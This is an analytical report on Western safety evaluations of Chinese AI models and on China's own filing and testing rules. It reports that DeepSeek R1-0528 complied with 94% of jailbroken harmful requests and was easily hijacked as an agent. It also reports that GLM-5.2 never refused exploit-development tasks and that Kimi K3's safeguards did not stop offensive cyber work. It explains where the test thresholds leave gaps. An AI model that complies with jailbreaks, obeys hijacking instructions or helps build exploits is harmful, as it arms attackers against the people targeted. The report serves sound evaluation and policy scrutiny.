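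Outsiders can still check much of this testing. The exploit-development tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore repeat the most damaging finding about that model's safeguards. The jailbreak prompts in the 2025 DeepSeek tests were also public, according to Ticong. A sceptic could combine such prompts with a different set of harmful requests and test whether R1-0528 still complies with nearly all of them.

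The new figure would probably differ from 94%, because results vary with the attack and the version of the model. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), for example, reports jailbreak success rates of 9.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% for its variant V3.2-Speciale. Both models are newer than R1-0528 and were tested with different attacks, so these figures can't be used to check CAISI's result.

An evaluator could also make a model look worse by running it badly. To avoid this with GLM-5.2, CAISI used the compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to serve, along with the settings Z.ai recommends. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It could not check its safety results this way, because Z.ai had published no safeguard or hijacking scores.

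### The eight-month gap

Private benchmarks caused the most argument when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI concluded on 1 May that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

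CAISI based the estimate on item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question. CAISI treats the models as the students. In the simple version it used, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

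CAISI used a formula in which a model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. It fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, a model with Opus 4.6's score would succeed about 76% of the time and one with GPT-5.5's score about 93%.

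CAISI got the eight-month figure by comparing the models' scores with their release dates. It shows how long ago American developers had a model of similar ability, but doesn't predict how long DeepSeek will need to catch up. A single score also hides large differences between subjects, as CAISI's nine benchmarks for V4 Pro show.

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
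| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
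| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI built PortBench itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and calls them "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them.

Takoe Kino's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) reports critics' claim that the gap was largest on the two undisclosed benchmarks. It gives CTF-Archive-Diamond as an example, but CAISI describes the CTF-Archive benchmark as public. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 most on that benchmark, by 39 points, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from only some of the tasks. On the two undisclosed benchmarks, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 and 33 points. Against Opus 4.6, V4 Pro's deficits are largest on the undisclosed benchmarks, by a margin of two or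 three points.

The critics have a better argument about the mix of benchmarks. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by at most seven points on the other six public benchmarks, so three benchmarks account for most of the visible gap. Small differences near the top can still matter, since a model that scores 90% on GPQA-Diamond makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that scores 96%. Even so, the measured lag would probably have been shorter if the suite had included more mathematics and less hacking.

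CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. That rules out one kind of cherry-picking, but an evaluator can also favor one side by deciding beforehand which skills to test.

Critics also called it convenient that CAISI's filter for price and performance left GPT-5.4 mini as the only American model in the cost comparison. The filter didn't affect the eight-month estimate, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of the comparison's seven benchmarks.

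The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised a different problem, which is that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it staying roughly constant. Both sources put American models ahead. A pseudonymous developer quoted by Takoe Kino denied that there was any gap, which is hard to reconcile with either source.

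The nine benchmarks measure whether a model can solve problems, not whether it is safe, and CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation reported no tests of refusals, hijacking or censorship. If DeepSeek's defenders are right that the model is closer to the frontier than CAISI thinks, any weakness in its safeguards is more serious, because anyone misusing it would have a more capable tool.

### Open-weight models against filtered services

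Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's. He argued that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones, so CAISI had blamed DeepSeek for a problem that all open models share.

He has a point about the layers. A closed service can screen requests and answers with separate filters and ban abusive users. UK AISI explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers can't apply such measures universally once the weights are public.

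CAISI kept this difference in its 2026 safeguard and hijacking tests, running the American models with their filters and GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without any. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model it would host without adding protection, but it is poor evidence of which developer trained its model better, because some of the American refusals may come from the filters. The tests also can't establish how safe the Chinese companies' own apps are, since CAISI did not query their services.

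Comparing open models with one another avoids the problem. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco researchers attacked eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They found serious weaknesses across the group, and attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. This supports Hartford's view that weak protection isn't unique to Chinese models, though it doesn't show that all open models are equally weak.

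**How much of the gap remains against gpt-oss?** Hartford overlooked a useful comparison in CAISI's 2025 report, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. He calls the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures.

CAISI's summary gives one pooled figure for the four American models, but that figure still limits how badly gpt-oss could have done. If the 8% jailbreak rate is a simple average, the four models' rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss could have reached 32% only if GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 had refused every request. Even then, R1-0528 would have complied almost three times as often. The table applies the same reasoning to the hijacking results.

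| Test | DeepSeek result | American average | Highest possible gpt-oss result | Smallest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | 32% | 62 of 86 points |
| Hijacking to steal login codes, reported by Ticong | 37% (R1) | 4% | 16% | 21 of 33 points |
| Hijacking overall | 12 times the average (R1-0528) | 1 | 4 times the average | 3 times as likely |

At least 72% of the jailbreak gap therefore remains if CAISI averaged the models in this way. The true share is probably higher, because Ticong reports that American models complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests. If that range covers each model separately, at least 82 of the 86 points remain, and filters on the closed services would explain very little of the difference.

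The hijacking results are less conclusive. CAISI compared R1-0528 with "U.S. frontier models" in that test, and it may not have counted gpt-oss among them. If it didn't, the twelvefold figure doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with an American open-weight model. GLM-5.2's later success against public attacks is more useful evidence, because it shows that a developer can release an open-weight model that resists at least the known attacks.

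Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and says this is because DeepSeek spent less on safety training. He may be right about the cause, but the weakness remains. He also wanted CAISI to test early American models such as GPT-3. That would show whether American developers had once made the same mistake, but it would be of little use to someone choosing a model in 2025.

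### American models with their filters off

CAISI sometimes tests American models with their filters switched off. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the American closed models ran without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have.

Testing without filters is the right choice for measuring capability. If a filter stops a model halfway through a simulated attack, the score reflects the filter and not the model's skill. The institutes measured how far each model could get in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of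 20 of the 41 tasks.

The same setup can't show whose safeguards are better. The institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, but they published no matching result for American models with filters on, so the assessment doesn't prove that K3 refuses less than its American rivals.

This objection doesn't apply to the safeguard results in the GLM-5.2 assessment, because CAISI switched off the American models' filters only for the capability tests. The earlier objection about comparing filtered and unfiltered models still applies.

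Readers can also misread the capability charts, which may exaggerate the practical advantage that American models would give an attacker. Customers of an American service normally can't use all the hacking ability that CAISI measured, because the service's filters are on, while someone who runs an open-weight model faces no such filters.

The K3 results are also preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Small differences on ExploitBench should be treated with some caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one. K3 scored 32%, well above both.

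### Political questions

Any test of political bias needs a standard, and CAISI used its own judgement of which CCP narratives are inaccurate or misleading. Hartford objected that CAISI never tested American models for American bias, and that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives.

The first objection is sound. CAISI can say that DeepSeek repeats more of the Party's narratives than American models do. But it didn't test how often GPT-5 repeats misleading claims that suit Washington, so it can't conclude that DeepSeek is more politically biased overall.

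Hartford's second objection bears on whether "censorship" is the right word. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "highly censored" in Chinese, but its score measures how far the model agrees with the Party's talking points. A model could agree with them because its developer deliberately trained it to, or because it learned from Chinese websites that had already removed other views, and the score doesn't show which. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so a filter in DeepSeek's app can't explain the scores of that company's models.

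A biased list of talking points is also a poor explanation for why Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost four times as high in Chinese as in English, because any bias in the list would affect both languages. Translation might account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

One independent evaluator has handled the problem more openly. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a study in which the benchmarking company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Vals AI counted an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, the answer described the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A Chinese official would reject that standard, but readers can tell what the score means.

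Even with that standard, Ozerov's results were mixed, and some Chinese models did criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. One answer doesn't establish how often the model does this, but it is evidence against treating every Chinese model as a mouthpiece for the Party, as is CAISI's low English score for Kimi K2 Thinking.

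### Disclosure and the AI Safety Index

The main objection to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the institute's own caveat that the index grades voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies. A company could therefore test its models thoroughly, report to its regulator and still get a poor grade.

A later review found that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of the companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found a safety result for the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch.

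The 3.6% figure is low partly because SemiAnalysis counted strictly. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship and then released seven smaller versions would get credit for one release in eight. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety and said that the lack of a published result doesn't prove a company ran no test. The review covered only Chinese companies, so the percentage alone can't show that American ones do better.

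DeepSeek illustrates the difference between testing models and disclosing the results. According to Arab48, the company says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal systems to manage risk. That may well be true, but customers can't tell from a general description how a particular release performed or whether the next one is better.

The objection therefore weakens the index as a measure of safety. But disclosure is more than a Western preference, because customers outside China also need evidence they can check, particularly for open-weight models that they will run themselves. The objection applies less to the grades for current harms, which are based partly on tests of model behaviour. The F grades for risk assessment and existential safety are good evidence that the companies have published no adequate plan, but weaker evidence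 about what they do in private.

### Which findings survive

| Finding | Most serious objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 complied with 94% of jailbroken requests | Private requests; filters on American services | A severe weakness in the downloaded model, and probably most of the gap with gpt-oss |
| R1-0528 was 12 times as easy to hijack | Possibly no open-weight American model in the comparison | A clear weakness under CAISI's attacks, but no reliable multiple for open-weight models |
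| GLM-5.2 never refused exploit development | No extra filter | The finding holds for self-hosted use, and outsiders can repeat the test |
| GLM-5.2 answered more biological questions than American models | Private questions; filters on American services | A difference between the products as people use them, not necessarily between the models' training |
| Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work | American filters were off | A finding about K3 alone |
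| V4 Pro trails by eight months | Choice of benchmarks | A lag on CAISI's suite, with no bearing on safety |
| DeepSeek and Kimi models repeat CCP narratives | CAISI chose the standard | More agreement with the Party in Chinese than in English |
| Chinese companies get low AI Safety Index grades | The index rewards disclosure | Too little public evidence, which is not proof of unsafe models |

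## What do China's own filing and testing rules check, and do they answer the criticism?

The safety tests that Chinese companies run for filing cover some subjects that CAISI left out, such as discrimination. But they mostly check what a chatbot writes in answer to ordinary questions. Companies don't have to try jailbreaks, hijack an agent or ask the model for help with a cyberattack, so a model could pass and still have the main security faults that CAISI found in DeepSeek.

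### Who has made the argument

Chinese officials have appealed to domestic regulation less than one might expect. The Ministry of Commerce came closest in its October 2026 reply to the American ban on DeepSeek, but it cited data laws and didn't mention the filing process, in which Chinese companies have to show how their models answer dangerous questions.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the critics, put the case better when it noted that Chinese companies have less to promise voluntarily because the state already regulates them. That is a fair defence against a low grade for missing promises, but it answers a bad jailbreak result only if the Chinese rules also require jailbreak testing.

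### How a company files a service

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, as Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) explains. They normally don't cover tools that only a company's own staff can use, or research that never reaches the public. Providers must assess and file services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

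A company offering such a service goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out which procedure applies. If it runs its own model, or an open-source model that nobody has filed, it usually needs a full filing. If its app merely calls a model that another company has filed, a simpler registration with the local regulator is normally enough.
2. It assesses the service's safety. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) allows the company to do this itself or hire an outside agency. The company marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence.
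3. It submits the assessment report with its filing, through the local internet regulator. The people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal part must sign an in-house report.
4. It displays the model's name and filing number in the product, a duty that 人民網日本語版's *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025) also describes.
5. It assesses the service again, in-house, after any important update to the model.

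The 2024 document lets a company report that it has not met some requirements, as long as it explains why. The document doesn't specify how many failures the regulator will tolerate.

The filing system has grown quickly. Companies had filed 611 services by 1 November 2025 and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by the end of October 2026, with another 955 registered applications. These figures count services and applications, so they don't show how many models or companies the regulator has examined.

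Regulators also enforce the rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign whose first phase targeted unfiled services, among other abuses. Mondaq reports that authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products in that phase, including websites, apps and agents. Penalties in 2025 mostly concerned content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. That June, for example, Shanghai's regulator summoned the makers of the companion app Zhumengdao over vulgar exchanges with its virtual characters.

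TC260 published a guide to safety incidents in September 2025. Companies must immediately report a serious breach of "socialist core values" or a large data leak if, for example, it happens five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. Few Western companies face a comparable duty for political content, but the guide gives some support to the claim that Chinese companies answer to a regulator.

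### What the safety test measures

The current test comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It builds on the 2024 TC260 document and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. Companies often help write technical standards, so their involvement isn't improper in itself, but it means DeepSeek is almost certainly familiar with the test.

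The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company has to write questions about all of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, harm to the national image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
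| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company then draws random samples from three banks of questions, which it should update at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automatic checking | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
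| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These numbers are the same as in the 2024 document, but their legal status is weaker. The 90% threshold is in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the two refusal limits, the bank sizes and the sampling rules are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in GB/T also means that the standard is recommended, although companies have a strong reason to follow it because regulators use it for filing. In the note to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

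Companies must also screen their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Western tests of the finished model don't examine the training data.

The content test applies to the model's original output, before any filtering, so a company can't pass just by adding a keyword filter to a badly trained model. This makes the test stricter than it may look. CAISI also tested DeepSeek's model without the company's filters, so the Chinese and American methods are more alike in this respect than the argument about them suggests.

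The test is also more lenient because the thresholds apply to the whole sample rather than to each risk. If a company writes 2,000 questions and gives one risk the minimum of 50, a model that failed all 50 and nothing else would have a failure rate of 2.5%, well within the permitted 10%. The refusal test has the same weakness. Twenty questions about one risk make up 4% of a bank of 500, so a model could answer all of them, refuse the rest, and still be expected to pass.

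### The Chinese and Western tests compared

| Subject | What the 2025 standard requires | What Western testers found | Could a model pass filing and fail the Western test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | At least 50 questions on each of eight risks, including harm to the national image | DeepSeek and Kimi models repeat Party narratives, mostly in Chinese | Yes, because the two tests reward opposite answers |
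| Discrimination | At least 50 questions on each of nine kinds | No CAISI result | No comparison possible |
| Jailbreaks | Monitoring for adversarial inputs, which assessors check in documents | R1-0528 complied with 94% of jailbroken requests | Yes |
| Agent hijacking | Monitoring for injection attacks, which assessors check in documents | R1-0528 was easy to hijack; GLM-5.2 was much harder | Yes |
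| Cyberattack help | No category of its own | GLM-5.2 refused no exploit-development task | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons help | No category of its own | GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models | Yes |

The standard requires companies to monitor inputs continuously to prevent "injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". An assessor checks this by reading the company's monitoring plans and logs. Nobody has to try to jailbreak or hijack the model and count the successes, as CAISI did. A model that refuses 95% of harmful questions when they are asked plainly, but complies with 94% of them after a jailbreak, would meet the refusal threshold. A careful company would probably include jailbreak prompts in its own question bank, but it can pass without them.

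The standard doesn't discuss agents that act on material written by strangers, which is understandable in a test designed for chatbots.

**Cyberattacks and weapons.** Requests for malware or a nerve agent could fall under the categories of terrorism, harm to someone's health or "other content prohibited by laws". A company might therefore include them in its test questions, but no rule sets a minimum number. The 2024 document included advice for companies to focus on malware and on biological and chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. It had no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice.

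GLM-5.2's exploits show how much the two approaches differ. Under the Chinese standard, models should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to induce illegal content, and answer all others. CAISI's exploit tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, so a company could reasonably conclude that its model should help with them under the standard.

On political content, China's rules explain the Western finding but don't rebut it. The test questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoids these subjects altogether will fail. Its answers also mustn't harm the national image. The safest way to pass is to answer in terms the authorities accept, which CAISI would count as repeating the Party's narratives.

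The rules don't fully explain why Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the Party's talking points far less in English than in Chinese, since the 2025 standard requires the question banks to cover every language a service supports. Moonshot may have trained the model more carefully for its Chinese users.

The Chinese assessment covers discrimination, privacy, the protection of minors and the quality of training data, while the 2026 CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 concentrated on security and misuse. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school might therefore learn more from the Chinese assessment, if the company published it.

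### Downloaded weights and private results

The filing rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. That definition doesn't cover a person who downloads a model and runs it privately. An American company that hosts GLM-5.2 for American customers is also outside the system.

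A Chinese company that offers the same weights to the public at home usually has to file the service itself if nobody has filed the model. According to Mondaq's filing guide, changing a filed model's prompts or connecting it to a document library doesn't normally require a new filing, but substantial retraining may. The CAC has published no precise threshold for how much retraining counts. A company in China that removed a model's refusals and sold the result as a chatbot would therefore probably need a new filing, while someone abroad could do the same without involving the CAC.

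Several of the required protections are also part of the service, so a downloaded model doesn't include them. A filed service must scan what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content and employ people to monitor its safety.

The standard requires providers of models on phones and other devices to activate the service through official channels, install a safety module and send updates for the list of banned words. These rules suit a phone maker that controls its software, but they offer little protection when a model's weights are open, because the person who downloads the weights can leave out the module.

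Filing doesn't make a model's test results public either. The notices identify services, and providers must tell users about a service's limitations and the models it uses. The standard doesn't require providers to publish their question banks, pass rates or assessment reports. Outsiders can learn that a service has a filing number, but not whether its model scored 91% or 99%, or which questions it failed. For the same reason, we can't say whether DeepSeek or Z.ai tested jailbreaks privately before filing.

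This seriously weakens the appeal to domestic regulation, but companies could correct it by publishing a summary of their filing tests with a sample of the questions. They could keep the rest secret for the same reasons that CAISI does. They have also signed voluntary AIIA safety commitments, but promising to test models doesn't replace test results.

### What the Governance Framework adds

Chinese regulators recognise risks that the filing tests leave out. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also discusses open-source models, whose flaws can spread to products that other developers build on them.

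The framework is strong evidence that Chinese authorities care about more than censorship. It covers weapons and open models, which is close to what CAISI and UK AISI have been testing. But it is guidance with no question bank or pass mark, so a company can't use it to show that a particular model is safe. The framework would answer much more of the Western criticism if TC260 required tests for the frontier risks it describes.

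### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The filing rules mostly don't apply to downloaded weights, but MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on some of them on 16 October 2026. Their draft would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's list of export bans and restrictions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 that would be banned and 26 that would need a licence.

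A company would need a licence to export the weights and core private technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above this size, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
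- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. It also covers cyber capabilities, presumably including tools that generate malware.

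MOFCOM gave safety as a reason for the planned AI export controls. A spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) said non-state actors could misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is much closer to the Western worry about open weights than anything the ministries said about CAISI's tests. Four days later, MOFCOM complained that Washington was overstretching national security in banning DeepSeek. That complaint is in some tension with the safety argument for China's controls, although a government can consistently believe that its own restrictions are better justified.

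Safety is only one motive, and for large models it may not be the main one. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The top-ten rule supports that reading, because a model could need a licence for being among the world's safest. That would be an odd way to protect foreigners from dangerous models, but it makes sense if Beijing wants to keep valuable technology at home.

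The exemptions also limit what the controls could do for safety. The controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public, so models people have downloaded would remain available. The government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Access through an app, website or API would need no licence, even if the underlying model were restricted. Exempting this access is reasonable on safety grounds, because the company keeps control of the weights and filters. An automatic licence for open weights is harder to justify on those grounds, unless the government first checks how easily someone could misuse the model.

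The ministries accepted comments until 15 November 2026, when the licensing rules and bans were still proposals. But one part took effect at once, so until the revised list comes into force, a company must register any export of the 40 technologies in advance. The form includes questions about the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use. The published accounts of the draft and the form include no requirement for a company to show that its model resists jailbreaks or refuses to help with weapons.

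### Did China clear DeepSeek and MiniMax for global use?

A week after the draft, several outlets reported that Beijing had approved DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models for global use. The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* called it a "milestone", and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* carried a Reuters report of "state approval". Readers could easily take this to mean the government had examined the models and found them safe.

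Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had "completed the registration process" and the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax confirmed to Reuters that it had completed the Ministry of Commerce's export registration for some recent and forthcoming models, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

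DeepSeek and MiniMax did register to export AI, but the headlines exaggerate what the registration means. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that it concerns China's own export requirements and gives no permission to operate in other countries. The post didn't name model versions or destinations, so readers couldn't tell which model DeepSeek had registered. It also included no safety results.

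Yuyuantantian also made a commercial argument, quoted in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, that a clear and predictable procedure would give users abroad more confidence in Chinese models. The procedure may reassure them that Beijing won't suddenly cut off their supply, but they would still need separate evidence that a model can resist attacks.

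## How have the Chinese companies themselves replied?

Chinese AI companies have rarely responded publicly to Western safety findings. Z.ai has done the most to respond, completing all three of the Future of Life Institute's surveys. DeepSeek has published its own safety tests, which partly confirm its critics' findings. Most of the companies' writing on safety either predates the best-known criticism or describes general practices without giving results.

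| Company | Western safety criticism | Direct reply | Nearest thing to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Easy to jailbreak and hijack; low index grades | None known | Its own tests of R1, published before CAISI's report |
| Z.ai | Mixed safeguards in GLM-5.2; low index grades | Answered every index survey; unclear whether it replied to CAISI | The survey answers |
| Alibaba | Low index grades | Left the surveys unanswered | Some published results on misaligned behaviour |
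| Moonshot | Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work | Unclear | Changes in K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | Not graded in the index; the main charge against it is distillation | None known | None known |

### Company by company

DeepSeek has attracted the most criticism and said very little about it. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the US government's ban on its products became public in October 2026 (Chan, 2026). Fortune ran the Associated Press report under the headline *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, but the response it described came from China's Foreign Ministry. One missed request for comment is weak evidence, but DeepSeek also appears not to have replied to CAISI's 2025 evaluation in the year after it was published.

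DeepSeek has responded in detail about V3's training data, but it has made no comparable statement about hijacked agents.

Z.ai had more reason to reply to CAISI, because the assessment of GLM-5.2 contained good news. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and found it probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. It is unclear whether Z.ai quoted the hijacking finding, disputed the exploit results or promised to work on them.

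Alibaba and Z.ai have denied American allegations of military ties, according to the Future of Life Institute. These denials don't concern safety tests, but they suggest the companies, like the ministries, find it easier to respond to accusations of wrongdoing than to test results.

Moonshot and MiniMax are harder to judge because the index doesn't grade them, so they had no survey to answer. MiniMax did confirm its export registration to Reuters, which shows that it talks to foreign reporters, at least about good news.

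### Who answered the AI Safety Index surveys

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire covers practices that outsiders can't see. The institute graded seven companies in its summer 2025 safety review, which came out on 17 July (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). It published questionnaire answers from three of them.

| Edition | Companies that answered | Chinese companies that did not |
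|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |

Only Z.ai and OpenAI answered all three surveys. Western companies have skipped surveys too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't answer the first but have since taken part, and xAI dropped out of the third. DeepSeek, however, has left three in a row unanswered.

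For the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud among the "participating companies", meaning the eight companies that received a grade. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight had submitted survey answers, so the listing does not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud did.

### What Zhipu disclosed

Of the five companies, Zhipu has probably given a Western critic the fullest account of its safety practices, in its answers of July 2025. Those answers are self-reported, and several are hard to reconcile with one another or with later evidence.

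In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu ticked "yes" when asked whether independent organisations had tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release. It then wrote that it intended to share the model with certain independent organisations, which it preferred not to name, so its answer doesn't show that any such testing had taken place.

Zhipu answered the follow-up questions as if the testing had already happened. It said that evaluators had used the model for more than three weeks with its safety filters off and no limit on queries, which would be generous access. It also ticked four arrangements for publishing the findings, ranging from letting evaluators publish without approval to publishing a report itself after possible redactions. The form allowed several answers because different testers can work on different terms, but Zhipu named no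 testers, so nobody can check any of its answers. OpenAI named five outside testers in its answer to the same question, and xAI said it had commissioned no external testing.

The survey asked whether companies had deliberately trained their models further on dangerous tasks to see how capable an attacker could make them, a question that bears directly on the risks of open weights. Zhipu claimed to have done this in at least three areas and listed biological, chemical and cyber risks, persuasion and politics, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI and OpenAI had not done it in any area. OpenAI said it instead tested versions trained without refusals, which it considered appropriate for models whose weights it does not release.

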